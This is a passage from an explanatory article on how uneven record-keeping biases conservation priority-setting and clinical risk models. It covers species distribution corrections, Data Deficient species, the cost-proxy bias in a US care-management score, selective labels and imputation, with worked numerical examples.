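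Arens and colleagues have since tested how much such corrections matter. Their basic deep-learning model used all the records and a mixture of random and target-group background. The corrected version merged records within cells, limited the number of cells sampled for each species, used only target-group background and gave rare species more weight. It also had a larger network, which made little difference. They compared these models with random forests, a standard method that fits each species separately. The table shows average AUCs.

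| Species | Deep model, basic | Deep model, corrected | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom recorded, thinly surveyed range | 0.823 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Often recorded, thinly surveyed range | 0.805 | 0.838 | 0.843 |
| Seldom recorded, well-surveyed range | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Often recorded, well-surveyed range | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.850 |

The basic deep model compared worst with random forests on species with the poorest data. After correction, the two methods were almost equal. The deep model did slightly better in well-surveyed regions, and random forests did better in the thinly surveyed tropics. On a second measure of accuracy, random forests had a clearer overall lead. An agency with sparse data therefore has little reason to prefer deep learning for its accuracy, and some reason to worry if a developer has skipped the corrections.

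OCELOT shares information more explicitly, by building each species' parameters from components for the species, its genus and its family. For the least-recorded third of its species, this slightly raised the skill score on left-out regions, from 0.072 to 0.075. Satellite data helped much more, raising the overall score by 51% compared with geographic coordinates alone. The score still fell sharply with distance, from 0.164 when the left-out blocks were about 10 kilometers across to 0.057 when they were about 600 kilometers across, roughly the size of the largest unsurveyed areas in the Congo Basin and the Amazon.

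These results also leave out the species with the fewest records. Van Merriënboer and colleagues had usable data on 480,013 species and modeled the 100,000 most recorded, which account for 99.66% of the records. The least recorded of these has 132 records, and the remaining species, about 380,000 with 132 or fewer records each, have no map. The problem also occurs outside deep learning. *Statistically Classified Marine Epifaunal Bioregions on the Southern Benguela Margin, South Africa* (2025) removed 76% of its species for apparent rarity before fitting a multispecies model, and acknowledged that the effect was unknown.

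Other recent models target rare species directly. *STELLAR* (2026) detected more of them than competing models, although one competitor had a slightly better score for precision and recall across all cutoffs. Its developers split the data by time, which is a weaker test of how the model performs in places where nobody keeps checklists. *Common to rare transfer learning (CORAL) enables inference and prediction* (2025) transfers information from common to rare species for a quarter of a million arthropods in Madagascar. Methods like this may become more useful as DNA sampling, microphones and cameras record insects in bulk, because these tools avoid volunteers' preference for butterflies over beetles, although people still choose where to use them.

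### Whether the corrections change priorities

The tests above scored maps rather than plans, but the Egyptian study by El-Gabbas and colleagues carried a correction through to conservation priorities. Their species models included each cell's distance from roads, cities and protected areas. After fitting the models, they set those distances to zero everywhere, so the maps showed what the models would predict if every cell were equally easy to reach.

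With the corrected maps, Zonation selected different priority areas, which held a larger share of the species' mapped ranges. The share rose more for mammals than for reptiles, and more with one modeling method than with the other. El-Gabbas and colleagues used the corrected maps for their final assessment and found that Egypt's reserves held about 15% of the average species' range, while the best sites of the same total area would have held about 22%.

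The change in priorities is clear, but the larger share is weak evidence of a better plan because the program scored each plan using that plan's own maps. The correction also assumes that distance from roads affects only observers. If gazelles avoid roads, the correction makes land beside roads look better for them than it is. The team warned that corrections do not always succeed and prioritized better data.

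For the other remedies, the evidence and the arithmetic suggest the following:

- **Thinning** has not reliably improved the maps, so a change in priorities after thinning may only reflect the loss of data.
- **Target-group background** improves maps of individual species, but its output needs further work before it can guide a plan. In the orchid example, the shares of all plants add up to 100% at every place. A planner who simply summed them would give a valley with 200 species the same score as one with 20.
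- **Occupancy models** can change priorities when detection differs between places. If surveys miss half of the occupied sites in every district, correcting for this doubles all the totals and leaves the districts in the same order.
- **Combined models** can change priorities for a similar reason, since they estimate how effort differs between districts.
- **Multispecies deep models** have so far improved maps of poorly recorded species only slightly compared with good single-species models. They could matter more by providing maps for species that a plan would otherwise omit.

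Target-group shares can still be useful if the planner turns them into range maps, using a separate cutoff for each species. Choosing the cutoff requires an estimate of how widespread the species is, which a structured survey can provide but presence records cannot.

An agency can test whether a correction affects a particular plan by running the planning program several times on the corrected maps and several times on the uncorrected ones. If the two sets of plans differ no more than repeated runs on the same maps do, the correction may have improved the maps but made no detectable difference to the plan. If they differ more, the choice of land depends on the correction's assumptions about survey effort.

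## Setting conservation goals for species that are poorly known

None of these corrections helps a species that has no map, such as the 212 that the Atlantic Forest plan left out. A planner who cannot repair the records can still change the objective. The planner can use better-known species as stand-ins for the missing ones, guarantee a minimum for every group or region, give poorly known species a different weight, or change how uncertainty affects a score.

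### Well-known groups as surrogates

A surrogate is a group of species, or a feature of the landscape, that planners protect in the hope of also protecting other species. Birds and mammals are often used as surrogates because their ranges are well mapped. A surrogate works when the other species need the same places it does, as when an orchid grows only beneath a well-recorded tree species.

Delso, Fajardo and Muñoz (2021), in *Protected area networks do not represent unseen biodiversity*, checked how well existing reserves cover 3,006 insect species. They modeled 1,002 species in each of three countries, divided equally among beetles, Lepidoptera (butterflies and moths) and Hymenoptera (bees, wasps, ants and their relatives). Targets for the share of a species' range that reserves should contain ran from 5% for widespread species to 80% for those with the smallest ranges.

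| | Costa Rica | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in reserves | 27.6% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Insect species that met their target | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Expansion of reserves needed to meet every target | 26% | 46% | 30% |
| Share of insect priority areas inside reserves | 50% | 20% | 9% |

The paper describes the remaining 40% or so of species as unprotected, which is too strong. Most of them had at least half of their target, and only about 15% of all the species had less.

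The last row shows how much the reserves overlap with the sites that a planning program would choose for these insects if no reserves existed. If the sites were chosen at random, the overlap would be roughly the figure in the first row. The actual overlap is nearly twice that in Costa Rica and less than that in the United States. Quite different sets of sites can meet the same targets, so low overlap is weaker evidence against the reserves than the missed targets are.

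This is only indirect evidence about surrogates. Governments put many of the older reserves where the scenery was good or nobody else wanted the land, so those reserves were not designed to protect birds and mammals. Delso and colleagues also did not run the same analysis on better-known animals. They cite earlier studies in which 25% of the mammals considered in Costa Rica and 18% of those in Mexico lacked protection, but those studies set their targets differently. Delso and colleagues excluded every insect species with fewer than 15 records, so their results do not cover the least-known insects.

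One direct way to test whether one group of species can stand in for another is to make a conservation plan for the first and count how much of the second it protects. Sayer, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction*, did this worldwide, using threatened land vertebrates (mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians) as surrogates for threatened freshwater fish, dragonflies, damselflies, crabs, crayfish and shrimps. Their index is 0 when the surrogate plan protects the freshwater species no better than random sites would, and approaches 1 as the plan gets closer to the best possible one for those species. When the plan favored places with many narrowly distributed species, all the land vertebrates together scored 0.66 and single classes scored between 0.45 and 0.56, so a mixture of groups is a better surrogate than any one of them.

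The score fell to 0.58 when the plan concentrated on the species with the smallest ranges, and amphibians alone scored only 0.21. Dragonflies and damselflies did best (0.81), probably because many of them need forest, as many land vertebrates do. Fish did worst (0.49). Springs, ancient lakes and cave systems can hold fish that live nowhere else but hardly any threatened land vertebrates.

These results are unusually good compared with the 464 earlier tests that Sayer and colleagues cite, which had a median of 0.12. The new tests also used map cells about 50 kilometers wide, so a cell that suits both a frog and a fish may contain a hillside for the frog and a river for the fish. Nitrogen levels in the water and demand on water supplies both scored below zero, so a planner would have done better choosing sites at random than using either measure.

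Any such test needs good data on the species the surrogate is meant to represent. Sayer and colleagues could include only freshwater animals known to be threatened, which leaves out the 23% whose risk nobody could assess. Delso and colleagues suggest using better-known members of the same genus or family as surrogates, rather than unrelated groups. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help with a family that nobody has surveyed.

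### Minimum targets

A minimum target guarantees a species, group, region or habitat type some protection, however few records it has. In the earlier example of two regions, capping one region at 70% of the budget cut the loss from 11% to 2%. That cap is equivalent to a 30% minimum for the other region. If the second region really is worth only a third as much, as the records indicate, the minimum causes a loss of about 3%. On average, the agency gains from the minimum if there is more than about a 23% chance that uneven recording explains the whole difference between the regions' records.

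Targets for single species usually depend on the size of the mapped range, so poor records can still distort them. The scale that Delso and colleagues used falls from 80% for ranges under 100 square kilometers to 5% for those over 50,000, in proportion to the logarithm of the area. A beetle that lives in 10,000 square kilometers should have a target of 24%, or about 2,440 square kilometers. If sparse records shrink its mapped range to 4,000 square kilometers, the target rises to 35%, or about 1,420 square kilometers. The original percentage would have given it only 980. The sliding scale therefore makes up for less than half of the shortfall.

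For species whose ranges have not been mapped, targets must be set for something else, such as the habitat they probably live in. Karst, limestone country with caves and underground streams, is a good candidate. Sayer and colleagues found that 24% of threatened freshwater crabs, crayfish and shrimps live there, compared with 12% of all species in these groups. Nitrogen and water demand failed as surrogates, but this is weak evidence against habitat targets because both measure human pressure rather than habitat.

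How a planner divides a habitat target affects which species are protected. A plan could protect 10% of a country's karst in one large block and miss every cave system elsewhere, each with its own shrimp species. A minimum for each river basin would spread the protection out, but minimums use up the budget quickly. If ten basins must each receive at least 8% of it, only 20% remains for places chosen on the evidence.

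### Species that the Red List calls Data Deficient

Many planners weight species by their category on the IUCN's Red List, which ranks extinction risk. A species is Data Deficient when assessors have too little information to place it in a risk category. *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* (2026) points out that four of the five assessment criteria involve abundance or distribution, so a lack of occurrence records can lead directly to this label. The label currently applies to 16,141 of 94,436 assessed animals, 6,317 of 76,864 plants and 290 of 1,302 fungi, according to Claerhoudt's *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* (2026).

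The Data Deficient label does not indicate a species' extinction risk, but policymakers often read it as Least Concern. Under the treaty on migratory species, governments would add a Data Deficient species to the most strictly protected list only in exceptional cases.

The estimated share of species that are threatened depends heavily on what is assumed about Data Deficient species. In the assessment of freshwater species by Sayer and colleagues, the share is 18% if none of the Data Deficient species are threatened and 42% if all of them are. The best estimate, 24%, assumes that they are threatened at the same rate as the other species, which would be right if missing information were unrelated to risk. The two are probably related, because rare species are harder to find.

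Counting poorly known species as safe is reasonable for birds, which are well studied. *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes* (2025) treats 41 Data Deficient birds as Least Concern, on the grounds that they are only 0.4% of bird species and no more likely than others to be at risk. For other groups, Claerhoudt discusses the opposite rule, which would count such species as endangered or critically endangered until better data arrive. This would protect some species before it is too late. It would also divert money from species known to be threatened, and Claerhoudt concedes that it could make the Red List more political.

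The third option is to predict the risk. Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, trained a model on 28,363 species of known status, using information such as range size, habitat and human pressure. It classified 56% of 7,699 Data Deficient species as threatened, and 85% of the amphibians among them. Assessors later gave 123 of the species a proper category, which allows a comparison of all three rules:

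| Rule | Species misclassified, out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 62 |
| Count all as threatened | 61 |
| Use the model's prediction | 29 |

The model's mistakes were also balanced, with 15 false alarms and 14 missed threats. But these 123 species may not be typical. Assessors can only reassess a species once they have enough information, so those that remain Data Deficient are probably more obscure.

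In *Inferring the extinction risk of marine fish to inform global conservation priorities*, Loiseau, Mouillot and colleagues (2024) used predicted extinction risk to rank areas for conservation. Of 4,992 marine fish species that were Data Deficient or had never been assessed, two kinds of model classified 1,337 as threatened and 2,582 as not threatened, and left 1,073 without a prediction. The team ran the prioritization software Zonation before and after adding these predictions, giving species a weight of 1 if they were not threatened, 6 if they were threatened and 2 if their status was unknown. The most species-rich regions hardly changed rank, but polar and subpolar seas and the waters around Pacific islands rose markedly.

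The predicted number of threatened fish may be too high. The models' test samples were half threatened and half not, and the better model wrongly labeled 24% of the non-threatened species as threatened. Only about 4% of marine fish of known status are threatened. If the share were the same among fish of unknown status, a model with these error rates would label 26% of them as threatened. The actual figure was 34% of the species it classified, which would fit a true share of about 18%. Loiseau and colleagues assigned a status only when more than 80% of a method's models agreed, which should have removed some false alarms, so the true share may be between 18% and 34%.

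A planner can use such a probability directly instead of forcing each species into a class. With weights of 1 and 6, a species that has a probability *p* of being threatened has an expected weight of

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 6 = 1 + 5*p*.

The weight of 2 for unknown species therefore implies a 20% chance that each is threatened. If that chance were 34%, the weight would be 2.7. It would be 3.8 at 56%, the figure Borgelt and colleagues predicted across many groups.

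More recent work estimates a continuous risk for each species. Pyron, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates*, calculated the probability of extinction within about 500 years for 33,281 species. They checked their results for birds against estimates based on how often birds moved between Red List categories from 1988 to 2016. For Vulnerable birds, the two methods gave almost identical average times to extinction, 1,693 and 1,691 years. For Least Concern birds, the model gave 8,953 years and the Red List method gave 3,347. Almost no birds are Data Deficient, so even the close match for Vulnerable birds is weak evidence that the model is accurate for poorly known species, such as a frog known from three specimens.

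Red List assessors make little use of predicted categories. *Prioritizing the reassessment of data deficient species on the IUCN Red List* (Cazalis, Santini and colleagues, 2023) explains that the predictions are often wrong for categories other than Least Concern and do not identify which formal criterion a species meets. The paper proposes ranking Data Deficient species by the chance that assessors could now classify them. Some of the information needed already exists, such as satellite evidence of habitat loss, and systematic use of indirect evidence helped reduce the number of Data Deficient bird species to 47. An agency could start with the Data Deficient species in its own region, which would cost much less than a field survey.

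None of these weights does anything for a species without a map. Six times zero habitat is still zero.

### Penalties and bonuses for uncertainty

A planner can also adjust a site's score for the uncertainty in that score. Suppose site A has an estimated value of 60 with a standard error of 5, and site B has 58 with a standard error of 20.

| Site | Estimate | Minus one standard error | Plus one standard error |
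|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| B | 58 | 38 | 78 |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else is known about the sites, B has a 46% chance of being the better one. The penalty turns this near tie into a gap of 17 points. Any bonus above 0.13 standard errors is enough to put B first.

Zonation has an optional setting called distribution discounting. The user supplies an uncertainty map for each species and chooses a multiple of it, which the program subtracts from the species' predicted value in each cell. Suppose a model gives a frog a 60% chance of living in each of two cells, with an uncertainty of 10 points in the surveyed cell and 40 in the unsurveyed one. With a multiple of 1, the values become 50% and 20%. The setting therefore penalizes poorly surveyed places when uncertainty is highest there, as it normally is in maps of model error.

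The prediction already allows for the chance that the species is absent, since a cell with a 20% chance of having a frog counts for a fifth as much as a cell certain to have one. A further penalty, meant to keep an agency from spending money where the species may be absent, makes sense when failure would be especially harmful. If the agency can buy only one site and the species has only one confirmed population left, it should probably buy the site with that population.

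Penalizing each site for uncertainty makes less sense for a large plan. If 100 sites like B have independent errors, their total estimated value is 5,800, with a standard error of only 200, because high and low errors mostly cancel. Penalizing each site by one standard error lowers the total by 2,000, as if every estimate were too high at once. Errors are partly correlated when they come from the same species models, so some caution about the total is justified, but rarely a penalty that large.

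The effect of a penalty also depends on whether the estimates are raw or shrunken. In the earlier example with raw estimates, a penalty of one standard error would cut the number of ordinary but poorly measured sites that pass by luck from 159 in 1,000 to about 23, but it would also cut the share of poorly measured sites worth 80 that pass from 69% to 31%. With shrunken estimates, the penalty would count the same uncertainty twice, lowering the earlier estimates of 56 and 76 to 47 and 72.

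A bonus for uncertainty favors poorly known sites because they might turn out to be excellent. This is useful if somebody will survey them and the agency can still change its plan. In the original CAPTAIN experiments, Silvestro and colleagues found that regular monitoring improved outcomes even when it was as inaccurate as volunteer surveys. A bonus is therefore a reasonable way to choose places to survey, but it is risky for buying land because cells with no data get the largest bonus, whatever their habitat.

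One practical compromise is to run the plan three times, once with a penalty, once with no adjustment and once with a bonus. Sites that appear in all three runs are fairly safe purchases. Those that appear only with the bonus belong on the list for the next survey.

### Asking people what the data leave out

A planner might also ask the people who live in a region. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, propose a version of CAPTAIN that would do this. The method comes from the training of robots and language models, where people compare a system's outputs and the system learns a reward that predicts their choices. CAPTAIN's reward would become, in essence,

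reward from biological and cost data + α × reward from human feedback,

where a larger α gives local preferences more influence.

People could give feedback by choosing between two maps, marking places such as sacred sites or hunting grounds, or answering questions in their own words, with a language model converting the answers into numbers. After each round, the program would produce a new plan for people to judge.

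Averaging ratings can hide disagreement among communities. If three groups rate one plan 9, 9 and 1, and another plan 5, 5 and 5, the first plan has the higher average, 6.3 against 5. Silvestro and colleagues prefer to maximize the rating of the least satisfied group, which selects the second plan. This protects a small group from being outvoted, provided the organizers know the group exists. They also warn that the most vocal and accessible people can dominate the feedback, so opinions have a coverage problem much like that of species records.

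The proposal has not yet been tested in the field. As a first step, Silvestro and colleagues suggest testing the software on language models that play officials and residents. This could show how much feedback it takes to change a plan, or how the software handles contradictory answers. They say this simulated feedback cannot replace consultation, partly because the models' training data contain so little Indigenous knowledge.

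When the data lack information about values, such as how much a forest matters to the people who hunt there, those people are the right source, and a species survey would not help. Preferences are a poor way to fill gaps in facts, however. For example, a fisher who knows that a rare crab lives in a certain spring could mark the spring on the map, and the program would then give that spring extra value. But the program would have no record of the crab, so it would not give extra value to other springs where the crab might live. The agency should record the sighting, have somebody check it, and add the crab to the species data.

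If both maps leave out the spring, choosing between them can't reveal that anyone cares about it. Silvestro and colleagues also note that locally led conservation can favor populated and accessible areas, where volunteers already record the most species. Feedback collected mainly from those areas could widen the original gap in the plan.

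## Finding and fixing undervalued need in health data

An illness usually appears in health data only if the patient reaches a clinic, a doctor looks for it and somebody records the diagnosis. People who get less care therefore tend to have fewer recorded illnesses, even if they are no healthier.

The steps used for species data still apply, but health data can go wrong in three ways that need different remedies. A model may predict the wrong thing, such as the cost of care. It may count untested people as healthy. Or it may have too little information about some patients to detect their risk.

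### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-care program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. By industry estimates, US organizations applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

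The researchers had the score's inputs, the label it predicted and the patients' later health, all of which outsiders rarely get to see. The label was the total cost of care. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so checking the score against its label showed no problem. But Black patients were in worse health at the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

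Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program without this disparity. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the disparity but does not predict what a better score would achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is unknown when a score is calculated.

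Averages for the whole sample help explain how cost hid the difference. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They spent more days in the hospital and made more emergency visits, but had fewer outpatient appointments. Dividing cost by conditions gives about $4,440 per condition for Black patients, 29% less than the $6,280 for White patients. This comparison is crude because some conditions cost far more to treat than others.

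### How unequal access joins a bad proxy to a coverage gap

Insurers keep records of the bills they pay, so the score's data on cost were probably close to complete. More years of bills would have made the predictions of cost more precise without making cost a better measure of need. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, call this use of one measure in place of another proxy substitution, and distinguish it from errors in producing a label, such as failing to test people.

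Unequal access connects the two faults. Cost can be written as

cost = illness × spending per unit of illness.

Spending per unit of illness has the same effect as a recording rate. If this spending is 29% lower for one group, each unit of that group's illness counts for 29% less in the objective. As Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, when people cannot get treatment, less is spent on it by definition.

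An analyst can identify the fault by imagining two changes. If the error would remain even with complete records of the label, the label is a bad proxy. If equal access to care would remove the error, unequal access is distorting the proxy. The cost score has both faults. Equal access would have made cost a fairer measure of need, but cost would still have favored people with expensive illnesses over people with dangerous illnesses that are cheap to treat.

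### Changing the label

The direct remedy is to predict illness. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the 2019 researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped predicting only future cost or only future illness.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the choice of label with a data audit called AEquity. The audit uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. For each group separately, an analyst trains the autoencoder on small samples of patients who share a label, such as "high cost", and tracks how fast the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows. The audit uses this curve to estimate how many patients a model would need, expressed as a power of two. If the estimates differ between groups, the label probably picks out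 different kinds of patients in each.

With a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (a factor of about 1.4 in the number of patients) when the label was total cost. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, changing the label only narrowed the difference. These results support the 2019 diagnosis by a different method, but they come from a reanalysis of claims data, not a trial of a new score in a working health system.

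Counts of chronic conditions are comparable between the two groups only if doctors diagnose both equally well. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes has one condition too few under the new label, just as she had too few bills under the old one. AEquity cannot reveal this because it compares only the patients who have the label.

A good label must also be detectable from the model's inputs. In the ECG study described earlier, models trained on tested patients ranked untested patients in the wrong order. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on narrower labels, using records from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient's heart arteries had been examined. They then applied these models to the untested patients in the American data.

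| Label used for training | AUC for serious events within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Acutely blocked artery | 0.709 |
| STEMI, a heart attack with characteristic ECG changes | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI, a heart attack without them | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal | 0.310 |
| Heart attacks and unstable angina combined | 0.517 |

Of the tenth of patients the blocked-artery model scored highest, 30.5% had a serious event, compared with 2.7% of the tenth it scored lowest. The unstable angina model ranked patients the wrong way round, with serious events in 5.7% of its highest-scored tenth and 34.3% of its lowest. The combined label mixed the useful signal with the misleading one, and the resulting model was little better than guessing, although the label seems clinically sensible because all these patients need care.

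A hospital that can use only ECGs should prefer a narrower label, though that label still leaves out patients with unstable angina and a normal ECG. To find them, the model would need other information, such as their symptoms.

### When "not tested" becomes "not ill"

Selective labels are outcomes that enter the records only if somebody makes a particular decision about a person, such as ordering a test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a version called disparate censorship, in which doctors test some groups less than others and the data count every untested person as healthy:

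recorded disease = true disease × tested,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, work this way. They require a blood culture, so a patient who never had one cannot have sepsis in the records. Chang and Wiens also cite evidence that doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, and 190 people in each group have a disease. The test for the disease is perfectly accurate, but doctors test 80% of group A and 30% of group B, regardless of symptoms.

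| Symptoms | People in each group | True risk | Recorded risk in A | Recorded risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60% | 48% | 18% |
| Moderate | 200 | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| Mild | 700 | 10% | 8% | 3% |

The records contain 152 cases in group A and 57 in group B. People in B with severe symptoms are twice as likely to be ill as people in A with moderate symptoms, but a model that predicts recorded disease from symptoms and group will rank them lower.

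If a program has 200 places, the model gives them all to group A and reaches 90 people with the disease. Giving the places to everybody with severe symptoms would reach 120. But the model's choice looks better in the records, with 72 recorded cases compared with 66.

Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs would fix this example. The recorded risk across both groups would be 33% for severe symptoms and 16.5% for moderate ones, which is the right order. In practice, other inputs, such as a patient's address or insurance, often carry much of the same information.

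Training only on tested people would also work here, since 60% of tested people with severe symptoms are ill in each group. But this requires that doctors choose whom to test without using information about the disease that is missing from the data. The doctors in the ECG study probably did use such information.

The same problem affects audits. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a system learns from a flawed goal when the disparity between groups is measured only among accepted people, whose outcomes are known. Auditors can instead predict the missing outcomes, but the audit then depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

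Treatment can also hide outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. Statistical corrections do not supply the true outcomes for the other patients. The study uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to them. These judgments add information from outside the records, but no one can check them against the true outcomes.

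### Modeling the decision to test

Chang and Wiens propose a correction for disparate censorship:

1. Train a model to predict disease, using only tested patients.
2. Train a second model to predict who gets tested, using patients' characteristics and their group.
3. Replace the zero for each untested patient with the predicted probability of disease.
4. Refit the disease model to these values, adding a penalty when the predicted chance of disease times the predicted chance of a test disagrees with the recorded label.
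5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The penalty lowers the estimate for an untested patient if doctors usually test similar patients, but barely changes it if they seldom do.

In one group of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the population, and the healthier group was twice as likely to get a test. A model that treated untested people as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657. The correction raised this to 0.787, and training only on tested people raised it to 0.815. But the correction was more dependable. Across different versions of the simulated disease, its lowest AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested people.

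Chang and Wiens also tested the method on 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as the truth, hid some of them according to simulated testing policies, and retrained the models. This is the degrade-and-rerun test from conservation planning. In the setting they highlight, the corrected model had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the complete labels. Three other methods produced a smaller gap between Black and White patients, but one of them had an AUC of only 0.342. The model was weak even when trained on the complete labels, so correcting for missing tests alone would not make it useful.

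The correction assumes that the data contain everything that links a patient's disease to the decision to test, and that group membership affects testing but not the disease itself. It provides no information about kinds of people whom doctors never test.

Weighting the tested patients has a similar limitation. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, it prevented the reversed ranking when the weights were based on each patient's true chance of being tested, but not when they were based only on the model's inputs. Those true chances depended on information that the model lacked.

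*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) presents a model that accounts for doctors knowing things that the data omit. In the model, a patient's risk is the sum of recorded factors and one unrecorded factor, and the chance of a test rises with that risk and with other influences, such as screening policy. Many combinations of these quantities could produce the same records, so the researchers add two pieces of outside knowledge: the share of the whole population that has the disease, and the fact that some characteristics affect testing only through risk. Height, for instance, may affect a woman's risk of breast cancer, but doctors are unlikely to send her for a mammogram because she is tall.

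They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and about 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. On these figures alone, anywhere from 1.5% to about 50% of all the women could have had cancer, depending on how many of the untested women had it. The researchers set the total at 2%, based on published statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested.

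Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who returned for a later visit, the rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. Without the fixed total, the model wrongly predicted that risk falls at the older end of this age range. Few women under 50 get a mammogram without a particular reason, so the youngest tested women were at unusually high risk for their age.

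The later visits are useful evidence because they include some of the women who had not been tested. But women who return may differ from those who do not, for example by getting more care in general. The published total can also be too low. If official statistics undercount cancer in a minority group because its members seldom get tested, a model that uses the group's total from those statistics will reproduce the undercount.

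### Thin records and patients' own reports

Some patients have seen doctors, but their records contain little of what they or their doctors know. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) uses data on 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research program that links volunteers' survey answers to their electronic health records. In the survey, 43% reported trouble affording care in the past year, and 35% reported delaying it.

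The researchers compared the conditions that people reported with those in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records were more likely to omit a reported condition if the person had delayed care or struggled to afford it. The differences were mostly modest. For example, records omitted 47% of reported hypertension cases in this group and 41% among people with standard care. Many of the omissions in both groups probably occurred because the program had records only from participating clinics.

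Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would receive a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. It correctly predicted 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed care.

The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, so the model may have ranked people about equally well within each group while giving lower scores to those with fewer recorded warning signs. If so, a lower cutoff for people with poor access would catch more of their cases but also produce more false alarms.

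These figures are less certain than they look because only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this part of the study (0.6%) received a new diagnosis. With so few cases, chance could account for several points of the gap, although the paper gives margins of error of less than one point for each group's result.

Adding patients' own reports to the model's inputs raised the share of cases caught among people who had trouble affording care from 58.2% to 69.4%, which largely closed the gap with people who had standard care. Adding only whether each person had standard care produced a much smaller gain. Zink and colleagues also found that the link between poor access and missing diagnoses doubled when they used only the previous year of records, so a model that uses older records too should be less affected.

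Self-reports depend on patients knowing their conditions and being willing to disclose them. Participants in All of Us often did not report an aortic aneurysm or a drug use disorder that was in their records, perhaps because the medical term was unfamiliar or the subject embarrassing. Self-reports also miss undiagnosed illness, and here the label misses it too. A person who developed diabetes without a diagnosis counted as healthy in both training and evaluation. The improved figure of 69.4% is therefore a share of diagnosed cases, and the share of all cases could be much lower.

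### Filling in missing test results

Imputation replaces missing values with estimates, such as the average of the recorded ones. Analysts who worry about differences between groups often use each group's own average, which can make the errors worse even though it seems fairer.

Suppose recorded blood sugar averages 100 across all patients and 110 in a small group. If doctors test members of this group only when they suspect diabetes, the untested members might average 95. The group average would overestimate the untested members' blood sugar by 15, and the overall average would overestimate it by only 5. But if the sickest members cannot reach a clinic, the untested members might average 115, and the group average would be closer. The recorded values are the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot determine from them which average to use.

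Jeanselme and colleagues found that the method used to fill in missing values can reverse which group's high-risk patients a model misses more often. They predicted deaths within a week among 36,296 intensive care patients from 67 laboratory tests, many of them missing. Filling the gaps with overall averages gave an AUC of 0.745, and using averages by ethnicity gave 0.744. They then assumed that the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk would get priority. The model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients with overall averages, but a larger share with averages by ethnicity.

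With a more elaborate imputation method, the model had an AUC of 0.736, which rose to 0.785 when it also received indicators of which results were missing. A doctor's decision not to order a test carries information, and a model can use it as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. But the indicators also widened the gaps in accuracy by sex and by insurance when the imputation accounted for group membership, and no method in the study was best for every group.

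Jeanselme and colleagues recommend running several imputation methods and reporting how each affects the gaps between groups. This takes little extra work because it needs no new data, but few researchers do it. They cite a review in which fewer than 10% of machine-learning papers on clinical applications reported their assumptions about missing data. Imputation also can't account for people who have never come to the hospital, because the dataset has no records for them.

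### Collecting records from underrepresented groups

Analysts can also use AEquity to decide which patients to add to a data set. They compare the estimated sample size for each group with the estimate for the groups combined. If combining the groups makes the data no harder to learn, the recommended approach is to collect a balanced sample. Otherwise, it is to collect more data from the disadvantaged group.

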